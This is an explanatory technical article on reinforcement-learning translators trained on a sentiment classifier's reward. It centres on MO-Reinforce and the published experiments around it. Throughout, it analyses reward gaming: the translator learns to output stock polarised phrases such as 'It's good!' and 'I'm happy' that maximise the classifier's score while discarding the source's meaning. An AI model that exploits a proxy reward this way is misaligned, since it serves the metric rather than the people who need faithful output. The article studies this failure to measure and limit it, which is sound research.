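# Optimising translations for a downstream classifier: how the reward erodes meaning and fluency, and how to measure and limit the loss

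## Translating for a human reader and translating for a classifier

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one language into another, usually so that people can read what they otherwise could not. But some translations are meant only for another program. For example, a company may translate German and Italian customers' posts about a product into English only so that a program can sort them into positive and negative. A program that assigns labels to texts is called a classifier, and one that runs after the translation step is called a downstream classifier. It needs much less from a translation than a person does, and a translation system can learn to provide only what the classifier needs.

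An invented German tweet reads "Endlich Urlaub! Drei Wochen ohne Büro, nur Meer und gutes Essen." A faithful English version is "Holiday at last! Three weeks without the office, just sea and good food." A much looser one is "I'm happy". A sentiment classifier might give the faithful version a 0.93 probability of being positive and "I'm happy" 0.99. Both get the correct label, positive, but "I'm happy" scores higher despite losing the holiday, the sea and the food. These probabilities are invented too, but a real system has produced the same loose translation. In *Machine Translation for Machines*, Tebbifakhr, Bentivogli and colleagues (2019) trained a translation system on a classifier's output, and "I'm happy" was among its translations of positive tweets.

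Their system belongs to a translate-then-classify pipeline. Software translates the text into a language with good tools, usually English, and an English classifier labels the translation. The label is then applied to the original text, on the assumption that a positive tweet is positive in any language. This approach is attractive mostly because English has more labelled data. Tebbifakhr and colleagues trained their English classifier on 1.6 million labelled tweets. For adaptation to German and Italian they had 583 each, which they increased to 772 by repeating negative ones. A classifier could instead be built directly for the source language, but with so few examples it may be weak.

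### Scoring a translation and scoring a classifier

Adequacy is how much of the source text's meaning a translation conveys. Fluency is how well the translation reads as ordinary text in the target language, regardless of its meaning. A translation can have one without the other. For example, "Finally holiday, three week no office, only sea and good eating" is an adequate translation of a tweet, but it isn't fluent. "I'm happy" is a fluent translation of the same tweet that conveys almost nothing beyond its mood.

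Judging these qualities by hand is slow, so researchers often compute a score against a reference, which is a translation that a person has written. BLEU, long the standard score of this kind, measures how many word sequences in the system's output also occur in the reference. (Newer metrics use trained models instead of counting words.) Suppose the reference for the second half of the tweet is "Three weeks without the office, only sea and good food", and the system's output differs only in having "just" for "only". Nine of the output's ten words occur in the reference, as do seven of its nine two-word sequences, five of its eight three-word sequences and three of its seven four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four fractions:

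$$\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{7}{9}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.658$$

Researchers usually write this score as 65.8, and they pool the counts over a whole test set instead of scoring single sentences. One harmless synonym has lowered the score by a third. "I'm happy" shares no word with the reference and scores zero. It would score low even if both of its words matched, because BLEU also multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, $e^{1-r/c}$, when an output of $c$ words is shorter than a reference of $r$ words. For two words against ten, the penalty is about 0.02.

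Classifiers have their own scores. Imagine ten tweets, six positive and four negative, of which a classifier labels five as positive and gets four of those five right. Its precision for the positive class is the share of its positive labels that are correct, 4/5 or 0.80. Its recall is the share of the truly positive tweets that it found, 4/6 or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

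$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by labelling everything positive when positive tweets are rare. For the negative class in the same example, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.70.

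A pipeline can score well on BLEU and badly on F1, or the reverse, because BLEU is calculated without the label and F1 without reference to the text's meaning.

### How a translation model learns

A neural translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a source text. Given the source $x$ and the words produced so far, it gives a probability to each candidate for the next word. The probability of the whole translation $y$ is the product of its words' probabilities.

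$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For "Endlich Urlaub!" a model might give "Holiday" a probability of 0.4 as the first word, then "at" 0.5, "last" 0.9 and stopping there 0.8. The probability of the whole translation, "Holiday at last", is the product, 0.144. For "I'm happy", the same model might give "I'm" 0.001, then "happy" 0.05 and stopping 0.8, for a product of 0.00004. This probability is tiny but not zero, and further training can raise it.

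In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make human translations of millions of source texts more probable. This objective doesn't measure adequacy or fluency directly, but the translators were trying to convey the meaning in decent prose, so a model that imitates them closely enough picks up both qualities. Tebbifakhr and colleagues trained their starting models this way on 6.1 million German–English and 4.56 million Italian–English sentence pairs from parliamentary debates, Wikipedia, news and similar material. The models reached BLEU scores of 30.48 and 28.68, respectively. The generic system is a model at this stage, before it is adapted to a classifier.

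Reinforcement learning offers a different way to adjust the same parameters. Instead of examples to imitate, it uses a score to raise. The model, seen as a probability distribution over translations, is called the policy. Training draws a translation at random from that distribution (a sample), and some outside procedure gives the sample a number, the reward. An update then changes the parameters so that well-rewarded translations become more probable. The goal is to maximise the expected reward, which for one source text is

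$$\sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y)$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the reward for translation $y$. Suppose only three translations were possible, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2. The expected reward would be 0.42 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.71. An update that moved a tenth of the probability from the translation rewarded at 0.7 to the one rewarded at 0.9 would lift it to 0.73. Real models have far too many possible translations to add up, so training estimates the sum from one sample or a handful.

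The reward can be any numerical score. Earlier work on translation used either a BLEU score against a reference or a rating from one to five. Tebbifakhr and colleagues used the probability that the downstream classifier assigns to the correct label, so their reward does not measure translation quality.

Each of these rewards is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want. BLEU is a proxy for a good translation, and so is the probability of the human translations in ordinary training. A proxy does no harm as long as the outputs it ranks higher are also better. In the opening example, the classifier's probability ranks "I'm happy" above the faithful version. That ranking is wrong for anyone who wants to know what the tweet was about, but it has not yet caused a problem for someone who wants only the label.

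### Why anyone would optimise for the classifier

Ordinary training gives sentiment no special weight. If a generic system drops the one word that marks a sentence as a complaint, the rest may still be translated decently, but the classifier no longer has the word it depends on. Tebbifakhr and colleagues argued that translation for a machine should preserve and even exaggerate the properties that matter for the task, even if this makes the translation worse for human readers. The strength of that argument depends on how much sentiment ordinary translation loses.

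In *How Translation Alters Sentiment*, Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko (2015) measured how translating Arabic social media posts into English changed their sentiment labels. They used 1,199 posts in Levantine dialect, which already had human translations, and 2,000 tweets from Syria. They also translated both collections with a statistical system, a type that neural models have since replaced. At least ten people labelled each text, with Arabic speakers labelling the originals and English speakers the translations. Both human and machine translation increased the share of posts labelled neutral. In the Levantine collection, it rose from 10.58% in the originals to 21.75% in the human translations and 27.34% in the machine translations. Among the Syrian tweets, it rose from 10.10% to 19.60% after machine translation. One human translator left out an Arabic expression of disgust, literally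 a wish that someone be loved by a gecko, which turned an angry post into a neutral question.

What English speakers perceive in a translation is one thing, and what a classifier can recover from it is another. Mohammad and colleagues also compared several sets of labels with the Arabic speakers' labels of the originals:

| Text | Who or what labelled it | Match, Levantine posts | Match, Syrian tweets |
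|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic original | Arabic classifier | 65.31% | 79.35% |
| Human translation | English speakers | 71.31% | not available |
| Machine translation | English speakers | 57.21% | 71.05% |
| Machine translation | English classifier | 62.08% | 79.16% |

The English classifier recovered the original sentiment from machine translations more often than English speakers did. It scored within about three points of the Arabic classifier on one collection and matched it on the other. This result may be partly an artefact, because the English classifier labelled only about 1% of the translated Levantine posts as neutral. It therefore guessed positive or negative even when translation had weakened a post's sentiment, and such guesses are often right in a collection with few neutral posts. Either way, translation caused only a small loss for the pipeline, although people noticed a large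 shift in sentiment.

Lohar, Afli and Way (2017), in *Maintaining sentiment polarity in translation of user-generated content*, tried to reduce the loss of sentiment in the translation step itself. They took 4,000 English tweets about the 2014 football World Cup with manual German translations, and built separate translation engines for negative, neutral and positive tweets. On 150 test tweets, a single engine trained on all three groups preserved the sentiment in 66.66% of cases, with a BLEU score of 50.3. The separate engines preserved it in 72.66%, but BLEU fell to 48.2. The gain amounts to nine tweets, and it shrank to three when Lohar and colleagues added a large amount of news and image-caption text to the training data. Choosing the right engine also requires knowing the sentiment before translating, and in a pipeline the sentiment is what the user wants to find out. With the wrong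 engine, preservation dropped to 47.33%. Still, the experiment is an early example of trading a little translation quality for slightly better sentiment preservation.

The problem persisted with neural systems. In *The Impact of Indirect Machine Translation on Sentiment Classification*, Poncelas, Lohar and colleagues (2020) translated customer feedback between English and three other languages and classified it as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 3.4 to 5.5 points for French and Spanish, and by more than 15 for Japanese, where their translation models were much worse. In one Spanish comment, "seguro volveré" ("I will come back for sure") became "I will return insurance", because "seguro" can also mean "insurance". This error turned a positive comment negative.

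These drops overstate the effect of translation, because each language had its own classifier and some were weaker than others. On the original sentences, the Spanish classifier was right 85.6% of the time and the English one 72.8%. In a fairer comparison from the same experiments, Poncelas and colleagues translated feedback into English and back, then ran the original language's classifier on the result. This keeps both the classifier and the test sentences fixed. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points for French, 0.4 for Spanish and 9.0 for Japanese. A round trip can restore some of the original wording, so these figures may understate the loss, but they suggest that decent translation reduces a binary sentiment classifier's accuracy only slightly.

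Translation damages finer distinctions more. In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) used three language models (EuroLLM, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2) to translate 7,386 English Reddit comments into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and back, then classified the results into 22 emotions. Macro F1 fell by 2.9 to 4.9 points on average, depending on the model, the prompt and the classifier. The loss for a single emotion could be much larger, and in the worst combination F1 for desire fell by 21.8 points. Asking the models to preserve emotion, tone and intensity improved EuroLLM's results by about a tenth of a point at best and made the other two models' results slightly worse. All three models have eight or nine billion parameters and ran in compressed form, so larger systems may well lose less. Wiśniewski and Czudy also removed neutral comments beforehand, so their figures do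 not show whether the lost emotion faded to neutral or turned into another emotion.

Translation can also add emotional language. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, translated a million-token sample of Italian science fiction into English with two systems. Both produced more emotion words than the source contained, a modest but statistically significant increase. For some classification tasks, translation may not matter. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) tested a classifier that detects which human values a sentence expresses, and found no evidence that translation hurt its performance once translated and original English sentences were matched for the number of values they contained. Detecting values is a different task from classifying sentiment, but the result is a reason to measure a loss before assuming there is one.

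In the experiments of Tebbifakhr and colleagues, translation lowered the English classifier's score slightly. Its F1 was 85.1 on the English versions of the test tweets, 83.2 on the generic system's translations from German and 81.6 on those from Italian, which leaves gaps of 1.9 and 3.5 points. With translation models trained on only 5% of the sentence pairs, the gaps widened to 5.4 and 6.9 points. A translator optimised for the classifier can recover about that much, and could gain more only if its output were easier to classify than real English tweets are.

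## Training a translator on the classifier's probability for the correct label

To recover those few points, Tebbifakhr and colleagues developed Machine-Oriented Reinforce, or MO-Reinforce, which continues training a generic translation system with a reward from the English sentiment classifier. Besides the system and the classifier, the method needs only a few hundred labelled texts in the source language. It doesn't need reference translations, and labelling a tweet as positive or negative takes much less work than translating it.

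Training changes the translation model but not the classifier. Suppose the model translates a tweet that a person has labelled negative. The classifier reads the English and gives a probability of 0.80 to negative and 0.20 to positive, so the reward is 0.80. If the tweet had been labelled positive, the same translation would have received a reward of 0.20. The classifier never reads the source text, so leaving out half of the tweet lowers the reward only if the omission makes the sentiment less clear.

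A simpler reward would be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The probability carries more information, because it distinguishes a translation that the classifier barely gets right, at 0.55, from one at 0.99. With this reward, training also continues to favour stronger sentiment after the label is correct.

The system uses the labels only during training. Once deployed, the translator receives an unlabelled tweet and has to infer the sentiment from the source words.

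### The objective and its one-sample estimate

For $S$ labelled texts, where $x_s$ is a text and $l_s$ its label, the objective is the expected reward summed over the texts:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x_s)\,\Delta(y, l_s)$$

Here $\Delta(y, l_s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $l_s$ when it reads translation $y$. Training increases $L$ by moving the parameters along its gradient, the direction in which $L$ rises fastest. The inner sum has too many terms to compute, but a standard identity makes an estimate possible. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient for one source text is

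$$\sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y, l)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is an average over translations, weighted by their probabilities. A single translation $\hat{y}$, drawn at random from the model, therefore gives an estimate of it:

$$\Delta(\hat{y}, l)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction that makes $\hat{y}$ more probable, and the reward sets the size of the step. Any single estimate can be far off, but the estimates are correct on average. This method is Reinforce, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The formula uses only the classifier's output, so the method would work just as well with any other program that returns a number.

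This method is best implemented from the gradient. Tebbifakhr and colleagues wrote their one-sample objective as $p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\hat{y}, l)$. Differentiating that expression literally leaves an extra factor of $p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$, which would shrink the updates for rare translations almost to nothing. *Automatic Translation for Multiple NLP tasks* (Tebbifakhr, Negri and Turchi, 2020), a follow-up in which one translator serves several classifiers, gives the gradient without that factor.

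### Beam search, one sample or the best of five

The formula doesn't specify how to obtain $\hat{y}$. Beam search builds several translations in parallel and keeps only the most probable beginnings after each word, so it returns text that already has a high probability under the model. Multinomial sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so its translations are more varied but worse on average. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared the two with BLEU as the reward. Sampling gave better results on all three translation tasks, but only by 0.16 to 0.28 BLEU points.

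Variety matters more when the reward comes from a classifier. The generic system learned its preferences from human translations, and the wording that suits a classifier best may be wording that a human translator would rarely choose. Tebbifakhr and colleagues therefore used sampling, and added a selection step. For each labelled text, MO-Reinforce does the following:

1. It samples K translations from the current model, with K = 5.
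2. It runs the classifier on each one and records the probability of the correct label.
3. It keeps the translation with the highest probability and discards the other four.
4. It updates the model with the Reinforce formula, using the kept translation and its reward.

The German holiday tweet can illustrate one update. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only five translations are possible, that the model has one adjustable score $z_i$ for each, and that softmax converts the scores to probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose also that the five draws produce each translation once. All the numbers are invented.

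| Candidate translation | Probability before | Reward | After MO-Reinforce | After Reinforce, if it drew the first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday at last! Three weeks without the office, just sea and good food. | 0.300 | 0.93 | 0.235 | 0.495 |
| Finally vacation! Three weeks without office, only sea and good food. | 0.250 | 0.91 | 0.206 | 0.171 |
| Finally holiday, three week no office, only sea and good eating. | 0.200 | 0.88 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
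| Finally leave! Three weeks without an office, only the sea and food. | 0.150 | 0.79 | 0.136 | 0.112 |
| So happy to be on holiday! Three weeks of sea and good food. | 0.100 | 0.97 | 0.251 | 0.078 |

MO-Reinforce picks the last candidate because it has the highest reward, 0.97. With a step size of 1, the update adds 0.97 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.873 to that candidate's score and lowers every other candidate's score by 0.97 times that other candidate's probability. The last candidate's probability rises from 0.100 to 0.251, making it the most probable translation. It mentions happiness, which the source doesn't, and omits the office.

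Plain Reinforce draws only one translation, most often the first. That candidate has a reward of 0.93, and its probability jumps to 0.495, while the last candidate drops to 0.078 even though its reward is higher. All the rewards are positive, so whichever translation is drawn becomes more probable. A reward of 0.97 instead of 0.93 only makes the step slightly larger.

Over many draws these accidents cancel out, leaving the effect of the feedback. Under Reinforce, a candidate's score changes on average by its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. The mean is 0.898, so the last candidate gains 0.10 × (0.97 − 0.898), or about 0.007 per update. Under MO-Reinforce it gains about 0.30, roughly forty times as much. A single draw produces the last candidate only 10% of the time, but five draws include it at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, and MO-Reinforce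 selects it whenever it appears.

The example exaggerates the speed of learning. Tebbifakhr and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, which would raise the last candidate in the toy model only from 0.100 to 0.101. The example also gives each translation its own score, whereas a real translator uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update on one tweet also changes how it translates every other tweet.

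Selecting from five translations per tweet means that one pass over 772 tweets takes 3,860 translations and as many runs of the classifier. Selection also makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, because the kept translation isn't a typical sample from the model. Drawing five translations helps only if they differ. In their 2020 follow-up, Tebbifakhr and colleagues pointed out that a model with one dominant translation will tend to produce it repeatedly, and each update then makes it more dominant.

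Researchers who train large language models have since adopted much the same selection step. One such method, RAFT, samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them by reward and keeps the best, as summarised in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026). In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested RAFT on mathematics problems with a seven-billion-parameter model. It raised average accuracy from 23.6% to 52.3%, compared with 53.9% for Reinforce and 56.3% for GRPO, a popular method that compares each response with the others in its group. An improved version of RAFT reached 56.1%. Training only on the best responses helped the model improve quickly at first, but it also quickly reduced the variety of the model's output, and GRPO eventually overtook RAFT.

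So picking the best sample is a reasonable way to train, though it doesn't always beat Reinforce. However, the reward in those experiments was much harder to game, because it depended on whether the final answer to a particular problem was correct, and no stock phrase can answer every problem. A sentiment classifier has only two labels, so a stock phrase for each may be enough to earn a high reward.

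### The experiment on German and Italian tweets

Tebbifakhr and colleagues tested the method on tweets that existed in English, German and Italian versions. The adaptation set had 386 positive and 197 negative tweets before they balanced it by repeating tweets. The test set had 1,572 positive and 601 negative tweets. They used the same English classifier, based on the pretrained language model BERT, for every translation system. For comparison, they ran this classifier on the human English versions of the test tweets, and ran German and Italian classifiers on the untranslated German and Italian versions.

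| Text that the classifier read | F1, German | F1, Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Untranslated tweet (classifier for that language) | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| Translation by the generic system | 83.2 | 81.6 |
| Translation after Reinforce | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| Translation after MO-Reinforce | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Human English version | 85.1 | 85.1 |

(In their discussion, Tebbifakhr and colleagues put Reinforce's gain over the generic Italian system at 0.8 points. The scores they tabulated give 1.2.)

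Most of the improvement comes from translating the tweets at all. The generic system beat the classifiers of untranslated tweets by 8.8 points for German and 6.0 for Italian. MO-Reinforce added another 1.2 and 2.9 points, which closed 63% of the remaining gap to human English for German and 83% for Italian.

Tebbifakhr and colleagues also adapted their weaker generic systems, which were trained on 5% of the sentence pairs and had much more room to improve. Plain Reinforce still slightly lowered the Italian system's F1, from 78.2 to 77.8. This may be because a weak translator produces fewer good samples, and Reinforce can only raise the probability of translations it has sampled.

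The rewards during training are consistent with this. The average reward stayed roughly flat under Reinforce but rose under MO-Reinforce, so the MO-Reinforce model was learning to produce text that the classifier labelled correctly with more confidence. The amount of labelled data doesn't explain the difference, since both methods used the same tweets, and around 500 of them were enough for MO-Reinforce to outperform Reinforce.

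### How large the gains are

In their abstract, Tebbifakhr and colleagues write that MO-Reinforce "significantly improves" the classifier's performance, but they report no significance test. A rough check is possible from the size of the test set. If F1 behaved like plain accuracy, a score of 84% on 2,173 tweets would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{2173}} \approx 0.008$$

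or 0.8 points. A different sample of tweets would typically shift the score by about that much. Reinforce's gain of 0.5 points for German, about 11 tweets, is therefore too small to mean anything.

Comparing two systems on the same tweets is more precise than this, because only the tweets that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there were 300 such tweets, chance alone would typically produce a difference of $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 tweets. MO-Reinforce's gain over the generic system corresponds to about 63 tweets for Italian and 26 for German. The Italian gain is well beyond chance. The German gain would pass the usual 5% threshold only if there were fewer than about 175 such tweets, and the published scores don't show whether there were.

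This calculation accounts only for variation in which tweets are chosen for the test set. Another training run would sample different candidate translations and produce a somewhat different model. F1 can also vary more than accuracy when one class is much smaller.

Later results from the same group make it more likely that the improvement is real. In the 2020 follow-up, Tebbifakhr and colleagues trained separate MO-Reinforce translators for four other combinations of language and task, and F1 rose on all of them:

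| Task | Generic system | MO-Reinforce | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish news topics | 82.58 | 88.36 | 5.78 |
| Spanish hate speech | 54.49 | 64.24 | 9.75 |
| Italian news topics | 75.43 | 76.86 | 1.43 |
| Italian sentiment (different tweets) | 51.89 | 70.27 | 18.38 |

The two biggest gains came where the generic system had done worst. A small gain is to be expected on the German tweets, because translation had lowered the classifier's score by only 1.9 points to begin with.

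### Why Reinforce barely used the feedback

Plain Reinforce raised BLEU by 0.83 points for German and 1.37 for Italian, although its reward didn't depend on reference translations. The reward itself hardly changed. The translations became slightly more like human ones, but the classifier's feedback seems to have contributed little to this improvement.

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, had seen something similar at eBay. Users had given one to five stars to 69,412 Spanish translations of English product titles, all produced by eBay's existing translation system. Training a new model with these ratings as rewards gave a BLEU score of 28.19, slightly below its starting score of 28.38. Random ratings also gave 28.19. Training the model to imitate only the five-star translations raised BLEU to 34.35, but an equally large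 random selection of translations raised it to 34.16. Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that the model gained mostly from exposure to translations of product titles, which were absent from its earlier training, and hardly at all from the feedback.

Exposure to tweets could have helped the Reinforce translator in the same way, since it was originally trained on parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and news. But the eBay model learned from the output of another system that already translated product titles, while the Reinforce translator had only its own samples to learn from.

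Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether a model can improve on a new kind of text by learning from its own output. They took a German–English model with a BLEU score of 20.35 on the new texts and trained it further in several ways:

| Further training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Imitating its own translations | 20.35 |
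| Reinforce, the same reward for every translation | 20.35 |
| Reinforce, BLEU as the reward | 22.62 |
| The same, minus the average of past rewards | 24.53 |
| Five samples per sentence, weighed against each other | 27.08 |

New source texts alone brought no improvement, except for a gain of about 0.1 points from imitation and the constant reward with a smaller learning rate. Otherwise, the model improved only when better translations earned higher rewards, and it improved most when training compared translations with one another. This makes exposure to new source texts a less likely explanation for the results on tweets.

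Another possible explanation is that training changes the shape of the model's distribution. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that Reinforce tends at first to make the most probable words even more probable, because it samples them most often. This happens even when every word earns the same reward. In a simulation with a realistic vocabulary of about 30,000 words, they gave the best word a reward of 2 and the ten initially most probable words a reward of 1. After 100,000 updates, the best word had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability had hardly changed even after a million updates. When they trained a real translation model on BLEU, its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, a small improvement of the kind that a more peaked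 distribution might produce by itself.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer disputed part of this, since in their experiments BLEU gains did not follow the increase in peakedness. The classifier's reward may also have carried some information about translation quality. A translation that turns "good food" into "bad food" gets both a lower probability for the correct label and a lower BLEU score. Tebbifakhr and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations. A run with random or constant rewards on the same tweets would have helped.

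The reward is flat because most tweets already get the correct label after an ordinary translation. Different samples therefore often earn similarly high rewards, as in the worked example, and the noise from drawing one sample at a time hides the small differences between them. The usual remedy is to subtract an average reward, called a baseline, so that samples below the average become less probable. With the example's mean of 0.898, the candidate that earned 0.79 would get −0.108, and drawing it would make it less probable. The Reinforce objective in the 2019 experiment has no baseline. Adding one might have closed part of the gap between Reinforce and MO-Reinforce, which led by 0.7 points for German and 1.7 for Italian.

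Relying more strongly on feedback has its own risks, as Kreutzer and colleagues also found at eBay. In another experiment, they rewarded translated product titles for containing words from the Spanish search query that had led a user to the product. The share of matching words rose from 45.96% to 68.12%. They had to combine this reward with ordinary training on logged translations, because otherwise the model would have learned to output only query words. MO-Reinforce had no such second objective.

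### What the classifier's gain cost

After training with MO-Reinforce, BLEU fell almost to zero in both languages. Typical outputs were "It's good!" for positive tweets and "I'm sorry" for negative ones. For the news topics in the 2020 follow-up, the translator usually turned stories about companies into "The company."

Tebbifakhr and colleagues described the tweet translations as fluent but not adequate, and the examples support this description. The experiment is therefore evidence of lost adequacy, but not of damage to grammar. It is a weak test of fluency, though, because a sentence of two or three words offers few chances to make a mistake. The BLEU score can't show whether the translations are fluent either, since an ungrammatical string of cheerful words would also have scored close to zero.

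## Why the output collapses into a few polarised sentences

Tebbifakhr and colleagues attributed their translator's short sentences to the classifier's reward, which leads to polarised output. Polarised text expresses one label so strongly that the classifier gives that label a probability near 1. The reward therefore explains why a translated tweet sounds happier or sadder than the original, but it doesn't fully explain collapse, where many different source texts receive the same few translations.

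The output collapses for four reasons. The reward depends on the source text only through its label, it grows with overstatement, the training method keeps reinforcing whichever sample scores best, and a class that earns low rewards has little influence on training. Tebbifakhr and colleagues identified the fourth in their 2020 follow-up. The first two, and the worked numbers throughout, are deductions from the reward's definition, not findings from their papers.

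### Only the label connects the reward to the source

Suppose that a German tweet leaves some doubt about its sentiment. Of all the tweets that the translation model can't tell apart from it, a share $p$ are positive. The English classifier gives a translation of the tweet a probability $q$ of being positive. The reward is $q$ if the true label is positive and $1-q$ if it is negative, so on average the translation earns

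$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

This formula depends on the source text only through $p$ and on the translation only through $q$. It has no term for subject matter, such as the sea, the food or the office. If a tweet about a holiday and a tweet about a football match are equally likely to be positive, the same English sentence is the best translation of both by this formula.

Every tweet that is more likely positive than negative ($p$ above 0.5) has the same best translation, the English text with the highest $q$, because the average reward rises with $q$. For tweets with $p$ below 0.5, the best translation is the text with the lowest $q$. A translator can therefore maximise this reward with only two sentences. With four news topics it needs four, provided that each topic has some text that makes the classifier practically certain of it.

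At that point the translator is doing the classifying. It has to work out the sentiment from the German and encode it in English, and the downstream classifier only decodes it. A choice between two sentences can carry at most one bit of information about the source. The outputs needn't even be proper sentences, since a nonsense string that the classifier scored at 0.999 would be a better code word than "I'm happy". The published outputs are fluent, probably because training started from a model that produces fluent English, and sampling can only select from what the model produces.

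If the collapse were complete, the pipeline would be exactly as good as the translator's own judgement of German tweets, which it learned from 772 labelled examples. The separate German classifier that Tebbifakhr and colleagues trained on the same examples had an F1 of 74.4, compared with 84.4 for MO-Reinforce. One possible reason for the gap is that the translator had already been trained on millions of German sentences paired with English ones, which may have prepared it better. Another is that the collapse was incomplete, and some translations kept enough content for the English classifier to use what it had learned from 1.6 million tweets.

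The BLEU score can be near zero even if the translator still renders some tweets in full. Suppose it translated one tweet in ten in full, using ten words, and shortened the others to an average of 2.5 words. The output would average 3.25 words per tweet, against ten in the references, and the brevity penalty alone would divide the score by about eight.

So the reward neither encourages nor penalises content beyond the label. A detailed translation with a $q$ of 0.99 earns exactly as much as "I'm happy" with the same $q$, so the pressure to drop the details comes from elsewhere.

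### Why a probability rewards overstatement

Take a tweet with $p = 0.7$, perhaps because it could be ironic. The table compares the average reward for four possible translations, using first the classifier's probability and then its natural logarithm as the reward.

| The classifier's probability of positive, $q$ | Average reward, probability | Average reward, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
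| 0.70 | 0.580 | −0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.620 | −0.639 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | −1.389 |

A translation that preserved the doubt would have a $q$ of about 0.7 and receive a reward of 0.58. One that removes all doubt receives 0.696, even though it will be badly wrong for three such tweets in ten. The reward favours removing doubt for every value of $p$ except exactly 0.5, and does so more strongly as $p$ moves towards 0 or 1.

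This also pushes out the details. Most words in a tweet are neutral, and some suggest the opposite sentiment. In the invented holiday example, the faithful translation scored 0.93 and "I'm happy" scored 0.99. If the tweet is positive with a probability of 0.95, dropping the holiday raises the average reward by 0.9 × 0.06, or about 0.05. The gain is small and the tweet loses its entire content, but the reward has no term for that loss.

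A logarithmic reward would remove the pull towards extremes. Its average is

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which has its maximum at $q = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Overstatement no longer pays, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number. At $q = 0.99$, each negative tweet costs 4.6.

But any English text that the classifier scores at 0.7 then gets the highest reward as a translation of a tweet with $p = 0.7$. "It was fine, I guess" might do for every such tweet, whatever its subject. The translations would distinguish more levels of sentiment than before, but they still wouldn't convey what the tweets said.

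The logarithm wouldn't prevent extreme outputs on the training tweets either. Each tweet has one fixed label, so a large model trained repeatedly on a few hundred tweets may memorise the labels. For a memorised tweet, $p$ is 0 or 1, and the best translation is as extreme as before. A second problem is that the logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the Reinforce formula makes samples with negative rewards less probable. Unless an average were subtracted from the reward, MO-Reinforce would pick the best of five samples and then lower its probability.

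With the probability reward, the balance of the training data also matters. If a translator couldn't distinguish the labels at all, $p$ would be the share of positive tweets. In the original adaptation set this was 386 out of 583, or 66%, so producing a cheerful sentence for every tweet would have earned an average reward of about 0.66. Repeating the negative tweets removed that advantage.

### Selecting the best of five, round after round

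Plain Reinforce used the same reward on the same tweets, but its output barely changed in the published experiment. It might have collapsed too in a long enough run, because it maximises the same expected reward. MO-Reinforce's output collapsed quickly because its selection step amplified this weak incentive.

The size of one selection step has a known limit. A standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average, over outputs of the new distribution, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, and identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that choosing the best of $n$ samples moves the distribution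 by at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For five samples, the formula gives 1.609 − 0.8, or about 0.81 nats. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the true value is close to it when every output is improbable, as is usual for long sentences. If no translation has a probability above one in a thousand, the formula is off by at most 0.04 nats for five samples.

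The five candidate translations of the holiday tweet are much more probable than that, but the divergence, 0.74 nats, is still fairly close to the bound. If MO-Reinforce draws five samples from them and keeps the best, it selects "So happy to be on holiday!" 41% of the time and "Holiday at last!" 51% of the time. The other three candidates together fall from 60% of the probability before selection to 8% after it.

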